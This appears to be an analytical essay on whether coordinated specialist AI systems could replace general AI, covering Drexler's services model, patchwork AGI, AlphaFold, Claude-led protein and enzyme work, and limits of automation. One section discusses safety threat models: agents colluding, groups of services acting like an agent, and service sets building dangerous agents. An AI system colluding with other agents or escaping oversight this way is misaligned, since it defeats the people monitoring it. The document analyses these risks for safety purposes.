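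The order in which the specialist models run can matter. For a patient with diabetic kidney disease, the pharmacology model may need a diagnosis and a kidney function assessment from other models before it can check whether a drug is safe. The models can also question each other. The last stage checks whether their answers agree and tests them against something outside the models, such as clinical guidelines, a simulation or a formal proof. If too much remains uncertain, the system refers the case to a human expert.

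Belova and colleagues want each specialist to learn from an explicit map of its field. For medicine they use a knowledge graph, a network of facts whose links connect pairs of things, such as a drug and the disease it treats. One program extracts the graph from reliable texts, and another follows paths through it to write practice questions. A path of three links becomes a question that takes three steps of reasoning. Developers then train a small model on the questions and can use the same paths to reward it for correct intermediate steps.

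In one experiment they describe, researchers fine-tuned a model with 32 billion parameters on about 24,000 such tasks, and it outperformed larger general models on 3,675 medical questions. In another, a model with 14 billion parameters was trained only on paths of one to three links but could also answer questions that needed four or five, and it beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on the hardest questions. Developers have since released stronger general models, so those comparisons are out of date, but the second experiment still shows a specialist combining familiar facts in longer chains than it was trained on.

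It is weaker evidence that specialists can do without generality. In both experiments the researchers started from an existing language model, so each specialist had already had broad training. The program that extracts the graph needs a small sample graph showing which kinds of link matter, and a general language model helps tidy up its output, so starting on a new field still takes some human judgement and help from a general system.

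Belova and colleagues think their society would approach the breadth of AGI as people added members, making a single general model redundant. They also argue that general models reason deeply only in fields with exact rules, like mathematics and programming. GPT-6 Astra's results on unfamiliar games make that claim harder to defend, although those games also have fixed rules. Their more practical argument is that a society of specialists would be easier to maintain. When guidelines for a rare disease change, a hospital could replace one specialist without retraining the others, and when an answer is wrong, engineers could often trace the error to one specialist or one handover between specialists.

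### What coordination costs

Each handover between specialists can lose information. With n specialists there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 5 specialists have 10 possible connections and 20 have 190. If all communication goes through an orchestrator, only n connections are needed, but the orchestrator has to understand what every specialist sends it.

Actual jobs use far fewer connections than this. Drexler points out that there would be little benefit in merging everyday work in organic chemistry, financial management, mechanical engineering and customer relations, because work in each field requires little knowledge of the others. A chemical plant manager has to coordinate all four but doesn't need most of the knowledge in each. He adds that a single system doing a complex job would still have to divide the labour internally, where people can no longer see it.

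He gives an example from machine translation. In one system, a managing component sends each fragment of a sentence to a few small networks out of a pool of thousands. During training, these networks came to specialise in different aspects of language without anyone assigning them roles. A model that looks like a single generalist from outside can therefore be a set of specialists inside. Unlike with narrow systems that are built separately and then connected, training shaped both the specialists and how they work together.

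Whether separate specialists outperform a general system depends partly on how reliably they hand work to each other. Suppose a job has five parts. A general system does each part correctly 95% of the time, so it completes the whole job correctly 77% of the time. Specialists do each part correctly 98% of the time, but the job now includes four handovers. The specialists complete the job correctly 80% of the time if 3% of handovers go wrong, but only 74% of the time if 5% do. They match the general system when just under 4% go wrong. This assumes that the general system loses nothing between parts and that nobody catches a bad handover. A final check would help the specialists, which is presumably why Belova and colleagues include one.

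Measured gains from organising models in this way can be modest. Belova and colleagues cite performance gains of 1.8% to 8.2%, at a lower computing cost, from MasRouter, a system that sends work to models of suitable size. They also report that structured debate between models improves decisions. These results suggest that good organisation helps, but they come from language models with broad training. They don't show what would happen if each model knew only one field and combining their work required knowledge that none of them had.

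The same caution applies to large teams of agents. When Fable 5.2 directed more than 1,000 helper agents to build an operating system, its success did not show what narrow systems can do together, because at least the director was a general model. Tomašev and colleagues list several advantages of digital teams over human organisations. Agents can exchange information very quickly, one coordinator can deal with every member directly, and the members can be copies of the same model, which makes them less likely to work against each other. The last advantage requires a model broad enough to fill many roles.

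Cost is the strongest reason to use specialists even when a general model is available. Tomašev and colleagues argue that a leading general model is too expensive for most tasks and that businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough. An orchestrator could send easy tasks to cheap specialists and reserve the expensive general model for the small share that remains.

### Powerful parts or weak parts

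Critics of Drexler's model argue that it is hard to make sure each service is safe if the services are very powerful, and that weak services are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified system.

A single service that took a kidney drug from target to trial plan would need a detailed understanding of biology, patients, regulators and the company using it. Calling it a service would not make it easier to control. The company could instead use 40 small services with simple, inspectable connections, but some work is hard to divide this way. Deciding whether to abandon a drug after a disappointing result draws on everything learned in the project so far, and it is hard to say in advance which service should hold which part of that knowledge. Many services would also need the same abilities, such as reading a scientific paper critically, and building and maintaining those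 abilities separately may be wasteful.

Whatever combines the weak services may then need a broad understanding of the world and the ability to carry out long plans, which would make it powerful too. One answer is to divide this job as well, so that one service drafts a plan and stops, people or other services examine it, and another service carries out the next step. No part would need to pursue a goal for months. The main disagreement is over whether such a divided planner could match an undivided one, and argument alone can't settle it.

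A related objection is that end-to-end training, in which one system is trained on the whole task and training determines the intermediate steps, tends to work better than combining separate parts that each have their own job. Programs with separate stages for grammar and vocabulary dominated machine translation until single networks trained on pairs of sentences overtook them. One reason is that the connections developers design between parts discard information. If the toxicity specialist passes on only a risk of 2%, the molecule designer doesn't receive any information about which part of the molecule caused the concern. A system trained as a whole can pass along anything that improves the result.

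Drexler accepts end-to-end training for individual services, but argues that broad competence consists of many different tasks, each with its own beginning and end, so no single task can be used to train the whole. Critics can accept this and still expect larger and larger pieces to merge as data and computing power increase. On that view, developers first solve the most complex tasks with separate parts and later replace these with unified systems, while moving on to still more complex tasks that again require separate parts.

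How far unified systems replace those built from separate parts probably depends on how much feedback is available. A translation system can learn from millions of sentence pairs, but a company that completes 20 drug trials a year would need 50 years to collect 1,000 examples of the whole path from target to result. It can, however, get plenty of feedback on individual steps, such as whether a molecule binds to a protein. Separate parts should therefore last longest in work where outcomes are slow and expensive to obtain, which includes much of what people hope to get from AGI. Even critics who expect unified systems to do better on familiar tasks have conceded that structured ones may cope better with tasks outside their training.

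### What language models changed

In 2019 it was reasonable to imagine that developers would build most services separately, but language models later showed that one general system could translate, summarise, answer medical questions and write code. By 2023 Drexler had accepted that this weakened but did not defeat his argument that a unified general system would be more complex to build than a set of services. He also thought that general agents might be easier to reach than he had expected, but he still saw no persuasive case that powerful unified agents would be more valuable or safer. He noted that general models are easy to adapt to focused roles.

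When many specialists are needed, adapting a general model can be much cheaper than training each one separately. Suppose a specialist costs $50 million to train from scratch, while a general base model costs $2 billion and each adaptation costs $1 million. The base model becomes the cheaper option at 41 specialists, and for 1,000 specialists the total is $3 billion instead of $50 billion. The real figures vary by task, but adaptation saves money whenever tasks share a lot of underlying knowledge, for the same reason that Baxter's learner needed fewer examples per task as the number of tasks grew.

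A set of specialists built by a general model depends on generality only while it is being built. A company could use a general model to produce 1,000 specialists and then switch it off. The company would then have breadth without generality, and it may not need the general model again for any benefit those specialists can deliver.

### General capability that nobody builds

The arrangements described so far have a designer, but Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that general capability might also arise without anyone designing the whole system, from agents that different companies built for different purposes. They call this the patchwork AGI hypothesis. Agents would delegate tasks to each other or buy skills they lacked, much as firms hire contractors. They might form stable groups, like a corporation, or trade in a market where prices direct work to the agents that do it best.

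For narrow agents to replace a general system together, they must be able to find each other and communicate, so shared protocols could matter as much as better individual agents. The network will stay sparse if every connection takes engineers a month, but if connecting agents takes almost no effort, it could grow faster than the measures meant to keep it safe. The change could also be sudden if someone introduced an orchestrator that was much better at matching tasks to existing agents.

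It might be hard to tell when such a system has arrived. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups that routinely solve tasks no member can solve alone, across a wide enough range of fields. They define AGI as a system that can perform any task humans can routinely perform, so a network could meet their definition through breadth alone. They also suggest tracking how often new collaborations produce qualitatively new capabilities, which is closer to a test of generality as chainable transfer. A network that was general in that sense would keep extending the range of tasks it could perform after the supply of ready-made agents stopped growing.

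The hypothesis is a warning about what could happen, and it doesn't show that narrow agents would be enough. Many agents in today's networks run on general language models, so a network's general capability could come largely from its individual agents.

### The safety case for leaving generality out

The safety argument for specialists is that people can test a fixed system for a bounded task more thoroughly than one that keeps learning and could take on any task. Drexler gives the example of a translation service, which may need wide knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology but applies it to one text at a time and then stops. Developers can limit what each service knows, what it remembers and which other services it can call. They can also have independently built systems criticise each other's proposals, which is harder when one agent does everything.

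Drexler sees no sharp division between safe services and unsafe agents. A set of services that can develop any other service can also develop a dangerous agent, and people with bad intentions could use obedient services to do harm. A group of services might also act like an agent even if no single service does, which Drexler says needs further study. If most of the services are built from the same base model, they may share its flaws, so a service that checks a design may miss the same problem as the service that produced it.

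Testing each agent separately is not enough to make a system of agents safe. Tomašev and colleagues warn that agents may collude or fail to coordinate, and that when many agents contribute to a harmful result, it is hard to hold any of them accountable. They propose confining agents to controlled markets, with monitoring and regulation in addition to tests of each agent. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) likewise argues that verifying individual agents does not ensure the safety of the whole system.

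The safety case for narrow systems is strongest when the set of systems is fixed and people coordinate it, because the set can't acquire new skills and people see what passes between the systems. The case is weaker if a general orchestrator does the coordinating, and weaker still if the set can build new systems for itself. Both changes let the set do more without human help, so a designer who wants a group of narrow systems to be as flexible as a general one has to accept some of the same risks.

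## Would the scientific and medical benefits survive with specialists alone?

A fixed set of specialist systems coordinated by people is the easiest arrangement to keep safe, but it is attractive only if it can deliver most of the cures and discoveries people expect from AGI. Some researchers think it can, and a few expect it to outperform a general system.

### The case for specialists

Advocates of narrow AI often start with an analogy to ordinary technology. Cars and airliners each serve a narrow purpose, yet a world built from such machines would look like magic to someone from the seventeenth century. These advocates see no sign that specialised technology is nearing its limits in medicine or energy, and some value AlphaFold, the program that predicts protein shapes, above all the chatbots. They concede that a superintelligent general system could probably do things that no network of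 narrow systems could, and that building every specialist separately might cost more. But they argue that the benefits narrow systems can provide would still make for an excellent future, at much lower risk.

The comparison with cars and airliners leaves out the inventors, who used general intelligence to design those machines. It therefore supports using specialist systems under human direction, but not using them on their own.

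In *Is AGI the right goal for AI?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus starts instead from the errors of large language models, the text-trained models behind chatbots. He wants the industry to concentrate on narrow tools engineered for particular problems, and cites the self-driving car company Waymo and Google DeepMind for good examples. He thinks AGI could change the world but is perhaps the wrong goal for now, and he put his name to Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI on the day his essay appeared. Much of his evidence concerns poor returns on companies' pilot projects, which has little bearing on science. His complaint about errors matters more, since a false value in a laboratory protocol can waste months if nothing catches it.

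Goldfeder and colleagues make the most theoretical case for specialists. They expect a system built to fold both proteins and laundry to fold proteins less well than one built only for proteins. Organisms that can live in many habitats are rarely the best adapted to any of them, and Goldfeder and colleagues argue that the same pressure will favour AI systems that fit their task closely. They add that even simple kinds of planning problem become intractable in the worst case, and that a specialist can avoid such cases by handling only a restricted range of situations. Their main mathematical support is the "no free lunch" theorem.

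### What the no-free-lunch theorem proves

According to the theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, no search or optimisation method beats any other on average across all possible problems. A similar result holds for prediction, and a very small example shows why.

Suppose there are three closed boxes, each either empty or containing a coin, which makes eight possible arrangements. A program opens the first two boxes and predicts what is in the third. If it finds two coins, two arrangements are still possible, and either prediction, "coin" or "empty", is right in one and wrong in the other. The same is true for the other three combinations the program might find. Every rule for predicting the third box is therefore right in exactly four of the eight arrangements, including a rule that ignores the first two boxes.

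Now suppose whoever filled the boxes tended to treat them alike. The arrangements with three coins and with no coins each have a probability of 30%, and the other six share the remaining 40% equally. When the first two boxes match, one program predicts that the third will match them too, and another predicts that it will differ. Both predict a coin when the first two boxes differ. The first program is right 73% of the time and the second 27%. The theorem still holds, but it doesn't apply here because the eight arrangements are not equally likely.

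Scientific problems resemble the second case. Most logically possible problems have no pattern at all, but proteins, cells and diseases all obey the same physics, and living things also share an evolutionary history. A method that exploits these regularities can do better than its rivals on every problem people care about and worse only on problems that never arise. Legg and Hutter make this kind of assumption when they give simple environments more weight. The theorem also applies to specialists, since AlphaFold would do no better than chance when averaged over every conceivable rule for folding proteins.

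Goldfeder and colleagues are justified in using the theorem against definitions of AGI that include anything computable. They also argue that a system that spreads a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. But medicine does not contain infinitely many unrelated tasks, and if learning one task helps with another, the system does not have to divide its effort between them.

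### When tasks help or harm each other in training

Training one model on several tasks can make it worse at each, an effect called negative transfer. Goldfeder and colleagues, drawing on an earlier review, say this happens because the tasks compete for space in the model or require conflicting changes to its parameters. They also acknowledge positive transfer, where training on tasks with a common structure improves performance on each.

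A toy model can produce both effects. Suppose each of two tasks requires the system to learn a single number, and the right numbers differ by d. The data for each task give an estimate with an average squared error of v. A specialist uses only its own estimate, so its error is v. A shared system that averages the two estimates and uses the result for both tasks has an error of:

v/2 + d²/4

Averaging halves the random error, which gives the first term. The second term is the error added by compromising between two different answers. The shared system has the lower error when d² is less than 2v. If v is 0.25 and the right numbers differ by only 0.1, its error is about 0.13, roughly half the specialist's. If they differ by 2, its error is about 1.13, more than four times the specialist's.

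The amount of data also matters. With a hundred times as many examples of each task, v falls to 0.0025. Separate specialists then do better on the two tasks that differed by 0.1, because the shared system's error is 0.00375, 50% higher than the specialist's. In this model, specialists do best when data are plentiful, and shared training does best when data are scarce and the tasks are similar. Many of the hopes attached to AGI, such as treatments for rare inherited diseases, involve subjects with little data.

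Large models can avoid much of the compromise. A network with billions of adjustable parameters can use some for one task and others for another, and share only those that help both. Goldfeder and colleagues allow for this when they write that the protein-and-laundry system would lose unless it recovered specialisation internally, as models do when they route each query to a different subset of their parameters. Much of current practice fits that exception. Engineers can therefore reduce negative transfer, and experiments are needed to show whether a specialist still wins.

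### AlphaFold, the specialists' best example

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein can do. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply, but working out the shape by experiment is slow. AlphaFold predicts the shape from the order.

The obvious approach was to calculate the physics of folding. This proved too hard even for proteins of moderate size, according to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021). *Starting at Go*, a history of the problem, recounts that by around 2010 researchers were turning to clues from evolution. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a change in one often goes with a change in the other. For example, when one becomes smaller, its neighbour may become larger and fill the gap. Researchers therefore line up versions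 of the same protein from many species and look for positions that change together. They can also use the known shapes of related proteins as templates.

DeepMind combined these clues with machine learning. Its first AlphaFold, in 2018, learned from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of experimentally determined structures. It predicted the distances between pairs of amino acids, then adjusted a model of the protein until the model fitted those distances. DeepMind entered it in CASP, a contest whose organisers keep the true structures secret until the predictions are in. *Before and after AlphaFold2* reports that it scored 68.3 in the combined harder categories, against 48.2 for the runner-up.

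AlphaFold 2, which competed in the CASP structure-prediction contest in 2020, had much of the problem's structure built in. One part of the network relates evolutionary evidence to the positions of amino acids, a second part places them in three dimensions, and the system feeds its output back in several times to improve it. *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*, a review, gives AlphaFold 2's total CASP score as 244.0, against 92.1 for the second team. Jumper and colleagues report a typical backbone error of 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 for the next-best method. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work.

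AlphaFold had advantages that few scientific problems offer. The question was fixed, a contest scored its predictions, and it learned from structures that biologists had spent decades collecting. Within those limits it applies broadly, and its developers have published predicted structures for the proteins of 48 organisms. No general system contributed to this, and biologists did not obviously lack anything that chainable transfer would have added.

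### What AlphaFold has changed in drug discovery

Knowing a protein's shape can help a chemist design a molecule that fits it, but isn't enough to tell whether the protein causes the disease, whether the molecule is poisonous or whether patients will benefit. In 2021 DeepMind's parent company, Alphabet, set up Isomorphic Labs to develop medicines using predictions of protein shape, with Hassabis as chief executive.

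Hassabis had expected AI-designed drugs to be in clinical trials by the end of 2025, but CNA's *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline* reported in January 2026 that he now expected the first trials by the end of 2026. In August, The Pharma Letter's *Isomorphic Labs* described several candidate drugs in the safety studies that regulators require before a first human trial, but nobody had yet taken one. When Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced $5 billion in new funding on 17 November, it said it was still "driving our first therapeutic programs towards clinical trials".

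This delay is weak evidence against specialists, because five years is a short time in drug development whether a person or a machine designs the molecule. But it does show that one superhuman prediction can do little to shorten the whole process, and Isomorphic Labs has responded by adding more capabilities. Its Drug Design Engine, which it presents as a bridge between structure prediction and real drug discovery, is a set of models that predict, among other things, how tightly a molecule binds. The company also uses human chemists and agents that reason about biological systems.

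The Pharma Letter cites the company's claim that the engine is more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the pairs of proteins and drug-like molecules that least resemble the training data. Nobody had independently replicated the result. If it holds up, specialist systems can also improve on cases within their field that are unlike their training data, without learning unrelated tasks.

### In mathematics, general models caught up

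The case for specialists looks weaker in mathematics. In 2024 Google DeepMind tried two specialised systems on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry, and AlphaProof wrote proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a program check every step. After people translated the problems into formal language, the two systems solved four of the six and finished one point short of a gold medal. A year later, general language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of that year's six problems, working in ordinary English and within the time limit for human contestants.

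General models then improved very quickly on harder problems. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems whose answers a program can check. The best score on it rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, but the organisers had corrected the problem set by then, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.

Open questions have proved harder. In a run with a fixed budget, AI solved only 2 of the 68 FrontierMath Erdős problems, which come from the long list of questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Yet Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) says that several Erdős problems are now being solved each month. Both figures can be right, because many people and systems work on the full list without a common limit on effort, and the easier problems are presumably solved first.

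In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, but OpenAI warned that the results without a formal proof could contain errors. Even a correct proof can be of little interest, so mathematicians will need time to work out which manuscripts contain discoveries.

These results count against the prediction that a system with broad training must lose to a specialist, but they do not show that mathematics needed generality. Developers trained the general models heavily on mathematics, and nobody has published what a specialist with the same computing power and effort would have achieved. A narrow system that searches for proofs, together with a program that checks them, might have produced the same mathematical results. The general models did spare people the work of translating problems into formal language, one of the connecting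 steps that human coordinators had to handle in 2024.

### A general model at the controls of specialists

The most detailed recent experiment in biology put a general model in charge of specialists. A clean comparison would instead give a general model and a specialist the same task and equal resources. Anthropic asked two Claude models to design small proteins that bind tightly to a target protein, as many medicines do. Claude used publicly available specialist models, rather than its own knowledge of chemistry, to propose shapes, write matching amino acid sequences and predict whether the result would bind. It chose where on each target to aim, combined the specialists in different ways, improved the designs over several rounds and picked which ones to make.

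Two outside laboratories then made and tested 1,320 designs, of which 354 worked, with at least one success against 14 of the 15 targets. When each model had 48 hours to work on many targets at once, one had a success rate of 26.7% and the other 22.6%. The first model's rate rose to 35.1% when it worked on one target at a time. Anthropic gives 10 to 15% as the typical rate for such campaigns. Against a protein called RBX1, Claude's rate was 40%, compared with 3.7% among entrants to an earlier competition.

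The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* notes that the headline figures are Anthropic's own. Claude's results and the typical rate also come from different conditions. Claude had a very long set of instructions on protein design and up to 12,500 hours of processor time for a 48-hour run, while the typical rate comes from other people's campaigns against various targets. The experiment did not test a fixed script running the same specialists, or Claude working without them, so it cannot separate the general model's contribution from that of its tools.

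It does demonstrate a saving in expert labour. Operating these specialists usually takes a trained person days or weeks, but Claude did it from written instructions and a collection of papers, with no further scientific guidance once a run had begun. A higher success rate matters less than it seems. If each design had an independent 12% chance of working, 30 designs would produce at least one success 98% of the time, compared with over 99.9% at a 26.7% chance. Experts with the same tools would probably also have found something on an ordinary target. On a difficult one, attempts tend to fail together, as Claude's did against maltose-binding protein, where none of 90 designs worked.

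General ability also did not reliably predict the result. For reasons Anthropic does not know, the weaker of the two models, Opus 4.8, designed working proteins against TNFα, a cause of inflammation that several important drugs block, while the stronger model, Mythos Preview, failed.

A second experiment in the same report is better evidence for generality. Claude Opus 5 received raw files from a laboratory's instruments and had to identify a compound and determine its purity. The manufacturer had not documented the format of one file, so the model worked out how to read it, then checked its reading against totals that the instrument had recorded for 2,664 scans. It calculated a purity of 96.4%, and the laboratory's figure was 96.33%. A specialist system for the final analysis could not have read that file unless somebody had prepared the system for the format. However, the test covered only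 one sample, and the laboratory already had software that could open the file.

General models also need specialists for work that must be exact. Laura Luebbert and her team asked several research agents to fetch sets of viral gene sequences from a public database. Even the best agents were not accurate enough to build a reliable dataset. Their accuracy rose to nearly 100% once they could use a small program written for the task.

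Specialists can also produce results that once would have seemed to require general intelligence. CAS, a chemical information service, reports that researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used Evo 1 and Evo 2, language models trained on genomes, to write complete genomes for viruses that attack bacteria. The researchers synthesised nearly 300 of these genomes and obtained 16 working viruses. A mixture of the new viruses stopped bacteria that had evolved resistance to the natural virus the designs were based on, while a comparable mixture of natural viruses did not. People chose the problem and ran every test, but narrow models supplied the designs.

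### The disputed enzyme discovery

In September 2026 Anthropic claimed that its general models had begun a discovery by themselves. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, from unusually large viruses that infect bacteria. A long series of repeated DNA sequences lies beside the gene for each enzyme. The announcement attracted so much attention because biologists also first noticed CRISPR as an odd series of repeats.

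*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes a search in which agents running Claude Mythos 5 looked for new reverse transcriptases in a database of 1.9 billion groups of related proteins. The agents worked for 21.5 hours without human input and filed 19 reports for people to review. One agent was reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme when it noticed a repeating pattern "by eye". It then counted the copies, checked them against systems that biologists had already described, and looked for earlier publications.

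In the company's preprint, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain why this might need something other than a specialist. Programs that survey genomes sort what they find by features that researchers chose in advance, so they miss other kinds of oddities. A human expert can notice these but cannot read billions of sequences. Yoon and colleagues argue that a language model can do both.

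Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said he and his colleagues had been studying the same enzymes for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that he came across the enzymes in 2022 and that a 2023 patent filing naming him as a co-inventor includes them. His team had not published its findings but had shared drafts and key results with Claude while using it for writing and programming. He suspects that this material helped to train later models. He was also struck that the agents had picked out the same 2022 experiment his team had analysed a year earlier. Another scientist confirmed that many people in the field knew of Mestre's work.

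Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published description of the system. It also said that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists had no access to those conversations. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that Anthropic acknowledged earlier research on the enzyme itself and claimed only to have recognised the repeats and the system they suggest. NDTV found no established evidence that the company had used Mestre's work, and Mestre says he cannot be sure that it did.

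Both sides could be right about the facts they know best, since two groups that search the same public data for the same type of enzyme may well find the same thing. The agents' session records support the claim that one agent noticed the repeats in the DNA it was examining, but they don't rule out that earlier training made it more likely to look there. Anthropic could test this by repeating the search with a model whose training ended before Mestre first shared his results.

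The dispute over credit matters less to the case for generality than it may seem. Mestre found the enzymes before Anthropic released Claude, so general human intelligence was enough to find them, and the agents' advantage was speed. A narrow program that detects repeated DNA is easy to write, and it could find every such system in the database once someone thought of running it on the DNA next to each reverse transcriptase gene. If the general model's search was independent, its contribution was to look for something nobody had asked it to find.

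The medical value is still unknown. Anthropic's scientists have shown that the repeats produce separate short RNAs, but they have not shown that the enzyme is active or works with these RNAs. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* quotes Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, who found the results very interesting but said they "don't demonstrate gene editing".

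### Four kinds of discovery

How much science would lose without general AI depends on the kind of discovery. Prediction with ample data would lose the least. AlphaFold shows that a specialist can exceed anything people or general models had managed, provided that people have defined the question and collected the answers. The toy model of shared training gives one reason to make such specialists fairly broad. A model of all proteins can help with a protein that has few known relatives, but this requires breadth only within biology.

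Narrow systems are also well suited to searches with an automatic check, because the check catches their mistakes and they can make a very large number of attempts. Proofs are the ideal case. Designing a binding protein fits less well, because the programs that screen designs are fallible and only laboratory tests can show whether a design works. General models now lead in mathematics and can operate the specialist systems in protein design, so doing without them would probably require more time and skilled labour. It is harder to find a result in either field that specialist systems with human help could not have reached eventually.

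The most plausible case for generality is that it may be needed to join ideas from distant fields. Amodei's example of CRISPR fits this case, because for 25 years nobody connected a feature of bacterial immunity with a need in medicine. If science has 200 fields, there are 19,900 possible pairs, and nobody can know in advance which pairs need a specialist.

Even so, narrow methods can find some of these connections. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that one group of papers described unusually thick blood in patients with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, while a separate group reported that fish oil makes blood flow more easily. He proposed fish oil as a treatment and later helped develop software that searches for such links. Such searches work when the two fields share a term like "blood viscosity". They are much less useful when someone has to recognise that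 two fields describe the same thing in different words, or that a method from one would solve a problem in the other.

There is little evidence that general models make such connections. The enzyme search stayed within genomics, and its independence is disputed. A general model has knowledge of many fields to draw on, but a convincing case would be a hypothesis that joined two distant fields, that specialists in both had missed, and that an experiment then confirmed. For now, this is the scientific benefit that would suffer most if generality proved irreplaceable, and the one that general systems have demonstrated least.

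Carrying a research programme through is a different kind of work, because much of it is coordination. Infobae's *Anthropic entra a la medicina* (2026) describes Mithril Medicine, a one-employee company that Anthropic bought in July. Its founder used Claude to coordinate experiments, data and deliveries across 11 outside laboratories, aiming to treat two rare forms of muscular dystrophy. During one week, Claude summarised a 341-page report on 113 antibody designs in under eight minutes, then revised a plan to include 89 of the designs after a team member rejected an earlier recommendation.

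Claude also made mistakes. The team examined six, and at least three had reached outside laboratories in emails that people had edited and sent. One email asked for too little material in each tube, and somebody corrected it in time. Two errors in production data went unnoticed for more than four days. Human review was therefore necessary but did not catch every mistake, and the outcome depended on both the general model and the people who checked its work.

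The programme reached its first promising result in mice in under 18 months. Seven treated mice had almost twice the grip strength of four untreated ones. But the researchers had not assigned the treatment at random, and they tested the two groups at least 126 days apart, with a move to new housing in between. The result may be real, but it is a weak basis for a claim about patients. It is even weaker evidence about the need for generality, since a conventional company with more staff could have run the same experiments with the same antibodies. Such a company would have needed more money, which can determine whether anyone tries to develop a treatment for a disease with few patients.

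### Where experiments and trials set the pace

Faster thinking shortens only the thinking part of the work. Suppose a new drug takes 12 years, with 4 for finding and preparing the molecule and 8 for trials and approval. If AI makes the first part ten times faster, the total falls to 8.4 years. If AI makes it instantaneous, the total is 8. So if a good set of specialists with human coordinators achieved the tenfold speedup, the best imaginable general system would save only about five more months. Anthropic itself says that many of the obstacles to faster drug development have more to do with policy and operations than with scientific capability.

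Intelligence can also change the trials, mainly by supplying better drugs. A common rule of thumb for comparing a drug with a placebo is that each group needs about this many patients:

16 / e²

Here e is the drug's average effect divided by the normal spread between patients. A trial needs about 1,600 patients in each group if e is 0.1, but 64 if e is 0.5. Recruiting 64 is much quicker, and for a rare disease a trial that small may be the only one possible. Choosing better targets would also help, by raising the share of drugs that succeed in trials. If that share rose from one in ten to two in ten, the number of new medicines would double without any trial becoming shorter.

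Whether better choices need generality depends on why drugs fail. Specialists with enough data could prevent many failures that occur because the molecule is toxic or binds to the wrong protein. But if drugs fail because researchers have misunderstood the disease, someone has to combine evidence from genetics, physiology and the clinic, and a general system could be very valuable even though it saves little time in the laboratory.

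Some waiting would remain with either AGI or specialists. A drug meant to prevent dementia over ten years takes about ten years to test, unless researchers find an early sign, such as a protein in the blood, that reliably predicts who will become ill. Finding that sign is a prediction problem, and a specialist could work on it using records from patients whom doctors have already followed for decades.

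## Would the economic benefits survive?

Clinical trials limit how much time faster research can save in drug development. Similar limits exist across the economy, because most products need many kinds of work, and automating some of it leaves people to do the rest. The abundance that a set of specialist systems could deliver therefore depends heavily on how much work remains for people.

### The limit on partial automation

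Suppose each kitchen cabinet a firm makes takes eight hours of labour for cutting and painting, which machines could do, and two hours for measuring rooms and dealing with customers. With 1,000 hours of labour, the firm makes 100 cabinets. If machines do the cutting and painting at no cost, and everybody moves to measuring and customer service, the firm can make 500 cabinets in the same 1,000 hours.

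In general, if machines do a share s of the necessary work for nothing and people do the rest, output can rise at most by a factor of:

1 / (1 − s)

The limit is 5 when s is 80%, 20 when s is 95%, and 100 when s is 99%. The last tasks therefore matter much more than the first. Automating the first 1% of the work raises output by about 1%, but going from 98% to 99% doubles the limit from 50 to 100.

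The formula assumes that the freed workers can do the remaining tasks. If none of them could, the firm would still make 100 cabinets, but with a smaller payroll. If half could, it would make 300. The formula also assumes that the firm can find enough wood and customers, that people don't get faster at the remaining tasks, and that every cabinet needs the same two hours of human work.

Firms can often relax that last condition. If cabinets became very cheap to make, for example, the firm might sell standard sizes and spend less time measuring. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which describes how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At σ = 0, tasks combine in fixed proportions, as in the formula. When σ is between 0 and 1, firms have some flexibility, but every task remains essential. At 1 or above, output could grow without limit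 even if machines did only one task infinitely well.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use a model of this kind, with σ = 0.3 as their main assumption. If all work starts out as human labour, and people are equally productive at every task, the model implies these limits on how many times output can multiply:

| Share automated | Freed workers idle, σ = 0.3 | Freed workers move, fixed proportions | Freed workers move, σ = 0.3 |
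|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.0 | 5 | 10 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 72 |
| 99% | 7.2 | 100 | 720 |

When σ is 0.3, automating 80% of the work and finding new tasks for the displaced workers raises output more than automating 99% and leaving them idle. Retraining people may therefore matter as much as increasing the number of tasks machines can do.

### Weak links

A product can also fail because of the quality of one task. *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* (2025) traces economists' models of such "weak links" to Michael Kremer's O-ring model of 1993. Kremer named it after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In this model, the value of a product is proportional to the quality of every task multiplied together:

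value = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

The quality of each task, q, ranges from 0 for complete failure to 1 for perfect work. If a product takes ten tasks and people do each with a quality of 0.95, it has 60% of the value of a perfect one. If machines then do nine of the tasks perfectly, its value rises to 95%. But if the person doing the tenth task has a quality of only 0.5, the product has at most half the value of a perfect one, however good the machines are.

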